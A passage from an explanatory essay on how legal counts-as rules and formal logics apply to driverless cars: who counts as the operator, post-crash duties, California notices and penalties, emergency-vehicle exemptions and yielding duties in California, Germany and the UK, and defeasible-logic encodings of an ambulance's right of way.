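Mobileye also did not want its cars to wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, had modelled this as a duty, so a car would sometimes have to force its way in. In the 2021 paper they made it a permission, so a cautious car can wait for a larger gap without breaking a rule. In Hohfeld's terms, they changed a duty to a privilege.

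Their analysis also exposes a limit of considering cars only in pairs. Mobileye's proposal makes a car responsible only for avoiding collisions between itself and others. But a car that keeps braking for no reason may cause the driver behind it to brake too and be hit by a third car. In the logic, having no duty to refrain from bringing about that crash is the same as being allowed to bring it about. A car can therefore respect everyone's right of way and still be partly to blame for a collision it was not in.

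### Who counts as the driver

Traffic law usually puts the duty to wait on a driver rather than on the car. The Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and defines a driver as a person. Under Article 34 *bis*, in force since 2022, the requirement to have a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical regulations and with domestic law on its operation.

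Lawyers use "deemed" to write counts-as rules. Here X is a vehicle using a compliant system, Y is meeting the requirement to have a driver, and C is the territory of the country whose rules the system meets. The article only stops the absence of a driver from being a breach. It does not make the software, the owner or the company the driver, so each country still has to decide who bears the treaty's duties on drivers, including the duty to give way.

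The United States is not a party to this convention, and its states differ on who counts as the operator. A 2019 Florida law deems the automated driving system to be the operator when it is engaged. A 2017 Texas law made the system's owner the operator. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage.

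| State | X | Status Y | Limits set by context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | The automated driving system | Operator | Traffic law, unless the context requires otherwise |
| Texas | The owner of the system | Operator | Only for judging compliance with traffic and vehicle laws |
| California | The person in the driver's seat, or whoever causes the technology to engage | Operator | The part of the code on autonomous vehicles |

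The last column matters because the same company can be the operator for one purpose and not for another. Texas, for example, treats the owner as the operator for traffic law, but that does not by itself settle who pays for an injury. Texas law also treats the system as licensed to drive, so the software has by statute a status that a human gets by passing a test.

Florida's choice sounds the most natural to an engineer, since the software does the driving, but a duty that rests on software alone is hard to enforce because software can't pay a fine or be deterred by the loss of a licence. Under California's definition, a private owner who presses a button and climbs into the back seat is presumably the operator, but it is unclear who counts as the operator of a robotaxi. The person who causes the technology to engage might be the passenger who taps "start ride", an employee who put the car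 into service that morning, or the company.

California has since separated some of the roles. The *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains a new term, "end user", for someone who owns or leases an autonomous vehicle but did not make its driving system. The department added the term to keep that person's responsibilities separate from the manufacturer's. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a manufacturer can qualify for a permit by showing that it can pay court judgments for collisions its vehicles cause, but the vehicle's owner must still show proof of financial responsibility.

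California's Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2028, distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), counts someone as a remote driver if they brake, steer or accelerate the car in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal, but does not drive it. The bill requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid in California, but has no such requirement for assistants. An assistant who tells a hesitating car that it may go around an obstacle might decide who goes first at a junction without counting as a driver.

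Who counts as the operator changes little for the planner at the junction, because the car has to wait for the van whether the operator is a person, a company or a program. But it matters a great deal for duties that a car cannot carry out by moving or staying still.

### Duties after a crash

In California, a human driver in a crash that injures someone has to stop, give their name and address, and give reasonable help to the injured, which can include arranging to get them to a doctor. A driverless car can stop, the company can supply its own name, and a remote employee can call an ambulance, but if the car is empty, there is no driver or passenger to press on a wound.

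Texas and Florida handled a driver's duties after a crash differently. Under the 2017 Texas law, the automated vehicle or any human operator must carry out the ordinary duties, which leaves the company to work out how a vehicle could do so. Florida's 2019 law lifts the duties to give information and help if the owner, or someone acting for the owner, promptly reports the crash to the police, or if the vehicle can alert them itself. In effect, alerting the police counts as doing what a driver would have done. That may often be good enough, but it changes what the injured person can expect as well as who provides it.

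GovBuddy's text of SB 1246 contains a partial substitute. From July 2028, a company notified of a crash will have to send a technician immediately if the car is immobilised, is blocking traffic or emergency access, is creating a hazard, or needs someone on site to remove it. The technician must be able to move the car by hand or have it towed, but the law assigns them no first-aid duties. If the car can drive away without obstructing anybody, notice of the crash alone does not require a visit.

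Other duties have no close human equivalent. Human drivers have to stay at the scene of a collision, but they don't have to record it. California's AB 1777 keeps a requirement that the car store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and that the data be preserved for three years.

The duty to obey an officer's directions has also shifted from the driver to a remote human operator, though the officer still has the same kind of power, in Hohfeld's terms, to create that duty. AB 1777 requires driverless cars to have a two-way voice link that lets responders reach this operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the responder directs, or let the responder move it. Officials can also order a company to keep its whole fleet out of an area.

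### Notices and penalties in California

When a human driver fails to yield, a police officer can write a ticket. For driverless cars, AB 1777 created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". An officer can issue one after seeing an apparent traffic violation while the car's autonomous technology is engaged. The notice states the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, unless the department sets another deadline. Officers have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

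The statute attaches no fine to a notice, rules out any presumption that the car is unsafe, and lets the manufacturer dispute what happened or whether it happened. A notice is therefore evidence of a violation and does not create one. A robotaxi that cuts off a cyclist has failed to yield even if no officer sees it.

AB 1777 splits a human driver's role among three parties. The violation is "by an autonomous vehicle", the operator is whoever caused the technology to engage, and the manufacturer handles the notice. Any of the three could be a defensible answer to the question "who failed to yield?"

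Notices matter mainly because the department can restrict a company's permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the department may now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather when public safety requires it. Being barred from part of a city would probably cost a robotaxi company far more than a traffic ticket. Another bill, AB 2193, proposed sending ordinary citations to the manufacturer when nobody was in the driver's seat. One version, reproduced by CalMatters, would have sent some citations to the registered owner instead.

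SB 1246 adds civil penalties starting in July 2028. A violation will not be a crime, but a city attorney or county counsel can sue, and a court can impose penalties that go to the city or county, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). The maximum is $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or meet the related duties, and $10,000 for each commercial driverless vehicle that obstructs or interferes with emergency or police operations for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. Ten robotaxis that blocked firefighters for 40 minutes after such a request could cost a company up to $100,000.

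The court must weigh how serious the interference was and whether it was isolated, and may consider causes beyond the company's control. Murga reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) that local transportation officials still want more say over how driverless cars operate.

The larger penalty depends on several statuses. The person who asks for the technician must be an "emergency response official", which in these sections also covers traffic and parking enforcement staff. A parking officer's request can therefore start the 30 minutes, but a bystander's cannot. The request also has to reach the company. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, mentions reports that responders waited up to 53 minutes to reach companies during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. If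 a firefighter is kept on hold that long, a court may have to decide whether she made her request when she dialled or when somebody answered.

These penalties are a poor guide to what the car should do. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for five minutes and then moves would not incur the $10,000 penalty, even if somebody died as a result. The duty to make way starts much sooner, when the ambulance has priority and needs the space.

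## What makes a vehicle an emergency vehicle, and what do others then owe it?

A robotaxi must make way for an ambulance behind it only if the ambulance meets certain conditions, which concern the type of vehicle, the purpose of its journey and the signals it is giving. When the conditions hold, the ambulance driver may break some traffic rules and other road users must make way, but the driver still has to avoid endangering people. In California, Germany and the United Kingdom, the driver's permissions depend on different conditions from other people's duties, so either can apply without the other. Storing both as a single status, "emergency vehicle", would therefore be a mistake.

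### Vehicle, journey and signals

Section 165 of California's Vehicle Code defines an "authorised emergency vehicle", a category that includes public ambulances and private ones that the California Highway Patrol has licensed to answer emergency calls. Section 21055, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21055*, adds conditions about the journey and the signals. The driver must be answering an emergency call, doing rescue work, chasing a suspected offender, or going to, but not returning from, a fire alarm. The vehicle must also show a red lamp to the front, and the driver must sound the siren "as may be reasonably necessary".

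If an emergency driver has an accident while breaking a traffic rule, a jury may have to check these conditions one by one. Under the standard instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 730. Emergency Vehicle Exemption (Veh. Code, § 21055)*, the defendant must prove that the vehicle was an authorised emergency vehicle, that its driver was responding to an emergency, and that the driver used the lamp and siren properly.

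The purpose of a journey is the hardest condition for other road users to check, because a fire engine going to a fire looks much like one coming back. Under the City of San Diego's *Official Business/Official Vehicles* (2008), a driver who contests a citation based on the journey's purpose needs a letter from a superior officer and a copy of the dispatch report. In Germany, DLRG Obere Hunte (2020), a local branch of the national lifesaving association, generally requires its crews to get permission from the control room before they use their exemption, and to record the trip in the logbook. These records can establish the purpose afterwards, but other road users cannot see them during the journey.

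Purpose alone can also make the difference. California's *Vehicle Code section 21057*, as published by Public.Law, bars police officers from using a siren or exceeding the speed limit while escorting another vehicle, except to preserve life or to move supplies and staff for a government agency during certain emergencies.

In British law, the type of vehicle is easily confused with the purpose of the journey. In the High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Issler & Anor* (2014), two volunteer paramedics faced charges for having sirens and blue lights on their private cars. Mr Justice Jay noted that the rules on fitting this equipment cover vehicles "used" for ambulance purposes, while the exemption from speed limits covers vehicles "being used" for them. "Used" describes the vehicle in general, and "being used" describes the current trip. An earlier court had therefore held that an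 ambulance did not have to cover its blue lamp when somebody drove it for private purposes. A program would need to store the vehicle's general use as a lasting attribute and update its current use on every journey.

Even the lasting attribute can be hard to define. In an earlier case, a Mr Lord-Castle claimed that his BMW was an ambulance because he kept bandages, a neck collar and a hand-held ventilator in the boot. The court rejected this, holding that a vehicle serves ambulance purposes only if people use it to convey the sick, injured or disabled. The paramedics' lawyer argued that on this test they would qualify if they drove casualties to hospital, but not if they saved them at the roadside and the National Health Service then drove them there. Bavaria avoids some of this difficulty by requiring an official decision. Under *Sonderwarneinrichtungen, Sonderrechte*, first-responder groups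 can get a special permit for blue lights and a horn, provided the organisation behind the group has sole control of the vehicle.

### What the emergency driver may do

In California, an emergency driver who meets the conditions may break rules on speed and right of way, among others. The court in *Kim v. County of San Bernardino* (2014) explained, in a passage Alexi reproduces, that under this exemption and section 21056, breaking one of these rules does not by itself make the driver negligent, but failing to show "due regard for the safety of others" can. In Hohfeld's terms, the driver gains a privilege to run a red light but keeps the duty of care.

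The United Kingdom gets a similar result with a rule that fits Searle's formula unusually well. Under *Provisions applying to signs in Parts 2 and 3*, part of the traffic signs regulations, a red signal normally prohibits vehicles from crossing the stop line. But when a vehicle is used for ambulance, fire or police work, and stopping would be likely to hinder that work, the same signal conveys a different prohibition. The driver may cross, but not in a way that is likely to endanger anyone or make another driver change speed or course to avoid an accident.

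A red light therefore counts as one thing for a delivery van and another for an ambulance. California lets the ambulance driver break the rule about red lights, whereas the UK gives the ambulance a different rule, so an ambulance that crosses carefully has not disobeyed the signal. The UK rule does not require blue lights or a siren. Neither does the exemption from speed limits in the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* (1984), which depends only on the purpose of the trip and whether keeping to the limit would be likely to hinder it. In Austria, emergency drivers may enter a junction on red only after stopping and making sure that they will not endanger anybody, according to the legal text on JUSLINE.

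German law calls the driver's permissions "special rights" and sets them out in section 35 of the road traffic regulations, the StVO. According to the text on BIMpedia, the police, the fire service and several other bodies are exempt from the regulations as far as their public tasks urgently require it. Rescue vehicles such as ambulances are exempt when the utmost haste is necessary to save lives or prevent serious harm to health. Neither exemption mentions a blue light or a horn. *Fahrerbelehrung Sonderrechte* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the army's exemption also covers commercial hauliers working for it, in a version of the section that took effect on 11 October 2024. An ordinary-looking lorry might therefore have special rights that no camera could detect.

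When German law requires a visible sign, the requirement is explicit. The same section lets postal vans use pedestrian zones outside delivery hours to empty letterboxes, but only while they clearly display proof that they are doing this work. It sets no such condition for the police car.

The German exemption also requires drivers to use their special rights with due regard to public safety and order. DLRG Kaufbeuren-Ostallgäu's *Sonder und Wegerechte Belehrung*, a briefing for rescue crews, explains that drivers may hinder or annoy other traffic but must never endanger it. *Feuerwehr im Straßenverkehr*, from the Bavarian fire brigade association (LFV Bayern), adds that they must still obey police directions, the criminal law and the limit on alcohol.

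Signals matter indirectly because of this duty of care. KFV Heilbronn, a district fire brigade association, warns that most departures from the traffic rules, such as speeding, running red lights and ignoring priority, endanger other drivers who cannot tell that somebody is using special rights. It concludes that section 35 then no longer covers such driving. A police car without its blue light and horn on can therefore have special rights but very few lawful ways to use them.

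### What everyone else must do

According to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21806*, other drivers in California must yield on the "immediate approach" of an authorised emergency vehicle that is sounding a siren and showing at least one red lamp to the front. They must pull over at once to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stay there until the vehicle has passed. Anyone in a lane reserved for certain vehicles must leave it. A traffic officer can direct drivers to do otherwise.

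The lamp must be visible from 1,000 feet (about 305 metres) in normal atmospheric conditions. This is a standard for the lamp, and a compliant lamp still meets it in fog, when nobody can see it from that far away. An engineer could easily misread it as the distance at which the duty starts. The section gives no number for "immediate approach". An ambulance doing 90 km/h covers 1,000 feet in about 12 seconds, so a car that pulled over at that distance would often stop early, and might stop for an ambulance that was about to turn off.

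A flashing light is also the wrong test for an emergency vehicle. The California Highway Patrol lists a steady red lamp as the one authorised emergency vehicles must have at the front, while the German equivalent is a flashing blue light. A detector that works in Munich could therefore miss the legally required lamp in San Francisco.

Section 38 of the German regulations attaches the duty directly to the signals. When a vehicle uses its blue light together with its horn, all other road users must clear the way immediately. Drivers may use this combination only in cases of the utmost haste, for example to save lives, avert a danger to public safety or pursue a fugitive. A blue light alone is a warning and does not create this duty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic*, road users must likewise leave room for a priority vehicle, and stop if necessary, when both its special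 lights and its sound signal that it is coming.

The treaty and German law differ, however, on when emergency drivers are exempt from traffic rules. The treaty lets countries exempt them while their special warning devices are in use. Section 35 has no such condition, so on its face the German exemption is broader.

No UK rule makes a siren and blue light count as an order to make way. Rule 219 of the Highway Code, reproduced in *Be Blue Light Aware* by the English ambulance trust SECAmb, advises drivers to let emergency vehicles pass "while complying with all traffic signs". The legal force comes mainly from the *Emergency Workers (Obstruction) Act 2006*, which makes it an offence to hinder certain emergency workers without a reasonable excuse while they are responding to an emergency. The offence does not depend on the use of lights or sirens. A false alarm also counts as an emergency under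 the Act if the worker reasonably believes there is or may be an emergency.

A driver who has no way of knowing about the emergency would presumably have a reasonable excuse. The *Emergency Workers (Scotland) Act 2005* (2005) deals with part of this problem more directly, since hindering a worker is an offence only if the driver knows, or ought to know, that the person is acting as an emergency worker. The explanatory notes give a uniform or a marked vehicle as possible evidence of this.

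The British lists of who qualifies differ. Lifeboat crews are on the 2006 Act's list of workers whom nobody may hinder, but not on the list of purposes that change the meaning of a red light. Bomb disposal is on the red-light list, but was not in the 2006 Act as Parliament passed it. A program that used one list for both rules would give one group a permission it lacks, or deny another a permission it has.

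### Four combinations of lights and siren

In the table below, a rescue-service ambulance is on a call urgent enough to qualify for exemption in both California and Germany. The lights are red in California and blue in Germany. Whenever the driver is exempt, the duty of care still applies.

| Signals | California: is the driver exempt? | California: what must others do? | Germany: is the driver exempt? | Germany: what must others do? |
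|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and siren | Yes | Pull over and stop | Yes | Clear the way immediately |
| Lights only | Only if a siren is not reasonably necessary | Follow the ordinary rules | Yes | Heed the warning and follow the ordinary rules |
| Siren only | No | Follow the ordinary rules | Yes | Follow the ordinary rules |
| Neither | No | Follow the ordinary rules | Yes | Follow the ordinary rules |

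The German driver is exempt in all four cases, but other road users have to clear the way in only one. If the program stored a single status and defined it by the conditions for special rights, the car would treat a silent, unlit ambulance as having priority. If the program used the conditions for clearing the way instead, it would wrongly record the same ambulance as breaking the law for carefully passing a red light.

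An ambulance driver can also lack the exemption while other drivers still have a duty to make way. Suppose the crew has no call and turns on the lights and siren to get home sooner. In both places the driver has no exemption and is misusing the siren. But section 21806 does not make other drivers' duty depend on the purpose of the trip, and under section 38 the light and horn are themselves the order to make way. On the wording of both texts, other drivers still have to obey. This is sensible, since they cannot tell whether the crew is on a call.

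Whether a siren creates a status or only indicates one depends on the status. In Germany, the horn helps create the ambulance's priority but not its exemption. In California, the siren helps create the priority, and also the exemption whenever using the siren is reasonably necessary.

### The Californian rules as a chain

The following simplified rules illustrate how the Californian law for a private ambulance can be put into Searle's form. The names "on emergency duty" and "signalling for passage" do not come from the code.

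1. An ambulance that the California Highway Patrol has licensed to answer emergency calls (X1) counts as an authorised emergency vehicle (Y1) in California. This status ends when the licence ends.
2. An authorised emergency vehicle whose driver is answering an emergency call (X2) counts as being on emergency duty (Y2) on a journey made because of that call. This status ends when the driver is no longer responding, for instance because the dispatcher has cancelled the call.
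3. A vehicle on emergency duty that shows a red lamp to the front and sounds its siren as reasonably necessary (X3) counts as exempt (Y3) where one of the traffic rules covered by section 21055 would otherwise apply. This status ends when the lamp goes off, the siren stops while it is still needed, or the emergency duty ends.
4. An authorised emergency vehicle that is sounding its siren and showing a sufficiently bright red lamp to the front (X4) counts as signalling for passage (Y4) on a California road. This status ends when either signal stops.
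5. A vehicle that is signalling for passage and is in the immediate approach to another driver (X5) counts as having right of way over that driver (Y5), unless a traffic officer directs otherwise. This status ends when the vehicle has passed, turns away or stops signalling.

Regulative rules then assign permissions and duties based on these classifications. The driver of an exempt vehicle may exceed the speed limit or pass a red light, with due regard for the safety of others. If the ambulance has right of way over another driver, that driver must pull over and stop.

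The chain splits after rule 1. Rules 2 and 3 lead to the ambulance driver's permissions, and rules 4 and 5 lead to everyone else's duty. Rule 4 starts from the authorised vehicle and doesn't require an emergency call, so the driverless car can work out its duty without knowing why the ambulance is hurrying.

If the siren breaks down on the way to a heart attack, rules 4 and 5 no longer apply and other drivers no longer have a special duty. The exemption in rule 3 may still apply on an empty street at night, where a siren is arguably unnecessary, but probably not at a busy junction. If the crew is only going home, rules 2 and 3 don't apply, but 4 and 5 still do. If a prankster has fitted a red lamp and a siren to a private van, neither rule 1 nor any rule after it applies. The van may look and sound like the ambulance, so the program must be able to treat rule 1 as probably satisfied and correct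 itself later.

### Parked emergency vehicles and police stops

A fire engine parked at a crash needs a different status from one that is approaching. Section 21806 requires drivers who have pulled over to wait until the emergency vehicle has passed, so a driverless car that applied this rule to a parked fire engine could wait behind it until the engine left.

"Move over" laws are meant for this situation. Gomez Trial Attorneys, a California law firm, explains that drivers must stay out of the lane next to the stopped vehicle or, if they cannot change lanes safely, slow down as they pass. The duty does not apply if a barrier separates the vehicle from the freeway. Rule 281 of the UK Highway Code, reproduced in Resolvo's *Rule 281*, gives similar advice. Drivers who see flashing lights in the distance should slow down and be ready to change lanes or stop, and must follow any directions from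 police or traffic officers about passing the scene. In Germany, a blue light without the horn can warn drivers of an accident scene.

A counts-as rule for California might be "a stationary emergency vehicle with its warning lights on counts as a protected roadside vehicle, on a road with no barrier between it and traffic". The status ends when the vehicle drives away or turns off its warning lights. The status entitles the crew to space and slower traffic beside them, whereas an approaching ambulance is entitled to a clear path. When an ambulance arrives at a crash and parks, it loses its right of way and gains this protection, perhaps within a few seconds. The software has to record both changes, or cars that stopped to let the ambulance through will stay stopped and block the road.

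A red lamp and siren can also mean that the police want the car itself to stop. In the 2005 version of the California code on Justia, fleeing from the police is an offence if the driver sees or should have seen the red lamp, the police car is distinctively marked and sounding its siren as reasonably necessary, and the officer is in a distinctive uniform. A driverless car should pull over both for an ambulance and for a police car that is trying to stop it. It may continue once the ambulance has passed, but has to stay where it is if the police car pulls in behind it.

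## How can "X counts as Y in C" be written so that a computer can reason with it?

A programmer can write a counts-as rule as an "if" statement, such as "if an ambulance has its siren and red lamp on, it is signalling for passage". Most logicians who study such rules think a plain "if" leaves out too much, and they have proposed several replacements since the 1990s. For a driverless car, the most important difference between these replacements is how they handle exceptions.

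### What a plain "if" leaves out

In classical logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. An ordinary bicycle has no siren, so "if this bicycle has a siren, it is an ambulance" is true, although no traffic code contains such a rule.

A plain "if" also doesn't show which institution a rule belongs to. An ambulance's lamp has to be red in California but blue in Germany, so software for both places must keep the two rules separate.

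Exceptions cause more trouble. At an auction, raising a hand may count as making a bid, but Governatori and Rotolo point out in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency* that it does not if the person also scratches their head. Classical logic cannot accommodate this, because a rule that holds for A also holds for A together with anything else. Under such a rule, if a siren and a red lamp give an ambulance right of way over a car, they still do after a police officer has told the car to keep moving. A programmer could add "and no officer has directed otherwise" to the rule, but every other exception would need a clause too, and the car would have to rule them all out before it could apply the rule.

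The word "if" can express a physical cause as well as a counts-as rule. If the crew presses a switch, the ambulance's lamp lights because of the wiring, but if the lamp and siren are on, the ambulance is signalling for passage because of the law. The logic in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard) keeps causation and counts-as separate. Engineers have a practical reason to do the same, because they need to know whether a fault calls for a mechanic or a lawyer.

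### Three formulas

In 1996, the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot tied the rule to an institution. They wrote "A ⇒ₛ B" to mean that A is enough to establish B in institution s, and linked this to an ordinary "if":

(A ⇒ₛ B) → Dₛ(A → B)

Here Dₛ means roughly "it holds in institution s that". So if a siren and a red lamp count as signalling in Californian law, then it holds in Californian law that an ambulance is signalling whenever it has both on. The reverse does not follow. According to Sileno, Boer and van Engers in *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, Jones and Sergot accepted that some conditionals true of an institution describe causes or logical consequences rather than what counts as what. Jones and Sergot's logic also blocks some bizarre inferences. For example, if a registrar's words count as marrying a couple, it does not follow that they also count as ensuring that either the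 couple are married or Nixon is impeached.

The weakness of this approach is the plain "if" inside Dₛ. Whatever follows logically from what holds in s also holds in s, so the rule still applies when an officer intervenes. Artosi and colleagues criticised another feature, an axiom that lets rules chain: if A counts as B and B counts as C, then A counts as C. Searle's stacks of statuses need some form of chaining, but exceptions can break a chain. For example, a Californian police car on escort duty is an authorised emergency vehicle, but it usually cannot gain the exemption from the speed limit.

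Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008), in *The many faces of counts-as*, start from the idea that counts-as statements classify things. Their weakest reading is:

[c](A → B)

"X counts as Y in C" can be read to mean that every X is also a Y in every situation belonging to context C. A stronger reading adds that the classification does not hold in all situations. On this reading, bicycles can count as vehicles, because only some laws classify them that way, but they cannot count as things that carry people or goods, because they do that under any law. The strongest reading also requires the rule to be one of those that define the context.

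Suppose a park bans vehicles, and its rules define a vehicle as anything that carries people or goods. "Bicycles count as vehicles" then follows from the definition, so nobody has to write it as a separate rule. In a traffic program, lawyers would need to check only the defining rules, and the computer could work out the rest. However, this formula also contains a plain "if", so programmers would have to write any exceptions into A or c.

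Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, combine counts-as rules with the regulative rules that depend on them. They write a counts-as rule as:

counts-asₙ(x, y | C)

In legal system n, x counts as y in context C if y follows from x and C under the system's counts-as rules, after a ranking has settled any conflicts. The legal system can be modelled as an agent whose beliefs are the counts-as rules and whose goals are the regulative rules. The counts-as rules run first. The regulative rules then use both the original brute facts and the new institutional ones, because a car with a duty to pull over still needs the location of the kerb.

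In their example, a fenced field counts as property, and a regulative rule forbids trespassing on property. A higher-ranked counts-as rule makes an exception for fenced fields by a river, which are not property. They also wrote a version without the word "property", which forbids entering fenced fields but permits entering those by a river. They sketched a proof that the same acts are violations in both versions, which supports Hindriks and Guala's view that people can rewrite a status as commands.

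By their own definitions, though, the versions seem to differ slightly. With the status, the goal that nobody enters the riverside field never arises, whereas without it the goal remains and the permission only stops entry from being a violation. A planner that pursued the legal system's goals as well as avoiding violations might therefore behave differently under the two versions.

Their notation also blurs Searle's distinction between X and C. It adds x to the conditions in C, so "a siren counts as signalling, given a red lamp" is the same rule as "a red lamp counts as signalling, given a siren". This doesn't affect which duties follow. In *Count-as Conditionals*, Yamada worries instead that logicians may not distinguish enough between a particular context and a type of context. A traffic program needs both, because its rule is about a type, such as junctions with four stop signs, and it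 has to recognise that a particular junction is one of them.

### Bicycles and bids

Sileno and colleagues argue that "counts as" covers two different relations. "A bicycle counts as a vehicle" classifies something, and a bicycle is a vehicle for as long as the classification applies. "Raising a hand counts as making a bid" describes an event that creates a bid, which remains after the hand comes down.

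A plain conditional works for the bicycle rule, but it needs additions to express the bid rule, because a bid lasts after the hand is lowered. Traffic law has rules of both kinds. To represent lasting changes, Sileno and colleagues use an extended Petri net, a diagram in which events move tokens between places. Raising the hand puts a token in the place for bids, where it stays until another event removes it.

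| Rule | Kind | When the status ends |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed ambulance counts as an authorised emergency vehicle | Classification | The licence ends |
| An authorised emergency vehicle with its siren and red lamp on counts as signalling for passage | Classification | Either signal stops |
| Stopping first at a four-way stop counts as gaining priority | Event | The car goes, or its driver waves another through |
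| An officer's wave counts as permission to pass a red light | Event | The car has passed, or the officer signals again |

Confusing the two would cause driving mistakes. If a program treated the officer's wave as a classification, the permission would end when the officer's arm dropped, perhaps while the car was still crossing the line. If it treated the siren as an event, the ambulance would keep its priority after the crew switched the siren off. The program therefore has to keep rechecking classifications and keep a record of events.

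Sileno and colleagues also propose that institutional facts "supervene" on brute facts, meaning that an institutional fact cannot change unless some brute fact does. This suggests a simple check for software. If right of way changes hands in a car's log while every recorded brute fact, including the time, stays the same, the program has probably made a mistake.

Under some counts-as rules, an event changes the rules themselves. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, calls these rule-modifying counts-as rules and gives the example of a government's vote that counts as enacting a rule change. Checking whether such a change is legal can be hard, because changing one rule may alter the context that another change depends on. King's framework also checks whether lower-level rules comply with higher-level ones and looks for the smallest amendments that would fix a breach. King ran the compliance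 checks in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming, on a case study of European data retention law. A similar tool might check a country's traffic code against a treaty.

### The ambulance, line by line

Governatori and Rotolo designed their logic for computation, since they thought the earlier conditional logics were hard to implement. It contains facts, rules and a ranking of the rules. Strict rules have no exceptions, while defeasible rules can lose to contrary evidence. "Defeaters" can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. If a conclusion is not already certain, a program may draw it defeasibly when three conditions hold:

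- At least one strict or defeasible rule supports it, and the program has established everything that rule requires.
- The program has shown that strict rules and facts alone do not prove the opposite.
- Every rule against it either has a condition that the program has shown it cannot establish, or loses to a stronger rule in favour whose conditions all hold.

The table applies this logic and a simplified version of state law to a driverless car on a California road with a vehicle, V, behind it. All the rules are defeasible. The example is an illustration rather than the output of a working system.

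| Line | Fact or conclusion | Basis | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V has the markings of a licensed ambulance service | Cameras | None |
| 2 | A bright red lamp is lit at the front of V | Cameras | None |
| 3 | V is sounding a siren | Microphones | None |
| 4 | V is 60 metres behind the car and closing | Lidar and radar | None |
| 5 | V is a licensed ambulance | Line 1 | Evidence |
| 6 | V is an authorised emergency vehicle | Line 5 | Counts-as |
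| 7 | V is signalling for passage | Lines 2, 3 and 6 | Counts-as |
| 8 | V is in the immediate approach | Line 4 | Counts-as |
| 9 | V has right of way over the car | Lines 7 and 8 | Counts-as |
| 10 | The car must pull over and stop | Line 9 | Regulative |

Line 5 does not come from a counts-as rule, because markings are only evidence that somebody has licensed the vehicle as an ambulance and do not make it one. Line 8 depends on a distance that the statute does not give, so this example assumes that anything less than 100 metres behind and getting closer is in the immediate approach.

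Now suppose a traffic officer at the junction ahead directs the car to drive on. The program has a rule that V does not have right of way over a car that an officer has told to keep moving, and this rule takes priority over the one used to infer line 9. The program can no longer infer line 9, or line 10, which depends on it. Lines 5 to 8 still hold, so V is still an emergency vehicle signalling for passage, and the car should still expect other drivers to pull over for it.

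If the programmer forgot to rank the two rules, neither would override the other. The program could not establish that V had right of way, so the duty to pull over would still disappear. That is harmless here because the officer should prevail. But if the ambulance came out of a side road, and the program also had an unranked rule that vehicles on side roads do not have right of way, that ordinary rule would cancel the ambulance's priority without an error message. Each new rule that could deny someone right of way therefore needs a place in the ranking, and choosing the ranking is a separate problem.

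The exception may also be attached to the wrong line. If the officer is waving the car through a red light to clear a path for the ambulance, the ambulance should keep its right of way. The exception should then apply to line 10, so that the car drives on but keeps any other duties that depend on line 9, such as not cutting in front of the ambulance. Boella and van der Torre draw the same distinction between a riverside field that is not property and one that is property but open to everyone.

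If the street is closed for filming, ambulance markings are weak evidence that V is licensed. But the filming does not show that V is unlicensed, since a real ambulance may be standing by. The rule for film sets should therefore be a defeater, which would block line 5 without establishing its opposite. Lines 6, 7, 9 and 10 would then fail, unless the car had better evidence, such as a match in a register of licensed ambulances.

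### What the middle term saves

A program could skip lines 6 to 9 and go straight from the facts to the duty. In *Tû-tû*, published in Danish in 1951 and in English in 1957, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross explained what would be lost by doing this. *On tû-tû* (Brożek, 2015) sets out the argument.

Ross imagined a tribe in which anyone who eats the chief's food, kills a totem animal or encounters their mother-in-law becomes "tû-tû", and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification ceremony. Ross thought the word referred to nothing and merely shortened the rules. He said the same of "ownership", which links many ways of acquiring a thing to many rights over it.

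Suppose there are m ways to acquire a status, and each brings the same n consequences. With the status, the law needs one rule for each way and one for each consequence, or m + n in total, instead of one for every combination, or m × n. The status therefore saves mn − m − n rules, or (m − 1)(n − 1) − 1.

| Ways to acquire the status | Consequences | Rules with the status | Rules without it | Rules saved |
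|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 48 | 34 |

If six kinds of vehicle shared the same eight duties or permissions, using the status "emergency vehicle" would reduce the number of rules from 48 to 14. Adding a seventh kind of vehicle would then take one new rule instead of eight, and adding a ninth duty or permission would take one instead of six. Boella and van der Torre compare this to data abstraction in programming, where engineers can change how a program stores something without rewriting the code that uses it. They recommend statuses when many regulative rules share the same conditions or when those conditions often change.

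The saving is smaller if the consequences of a status depend on how something qualifies for it. In British law, for example, nobody may obstruct lifeboat crews, but the crews have no permission to cross a red light.

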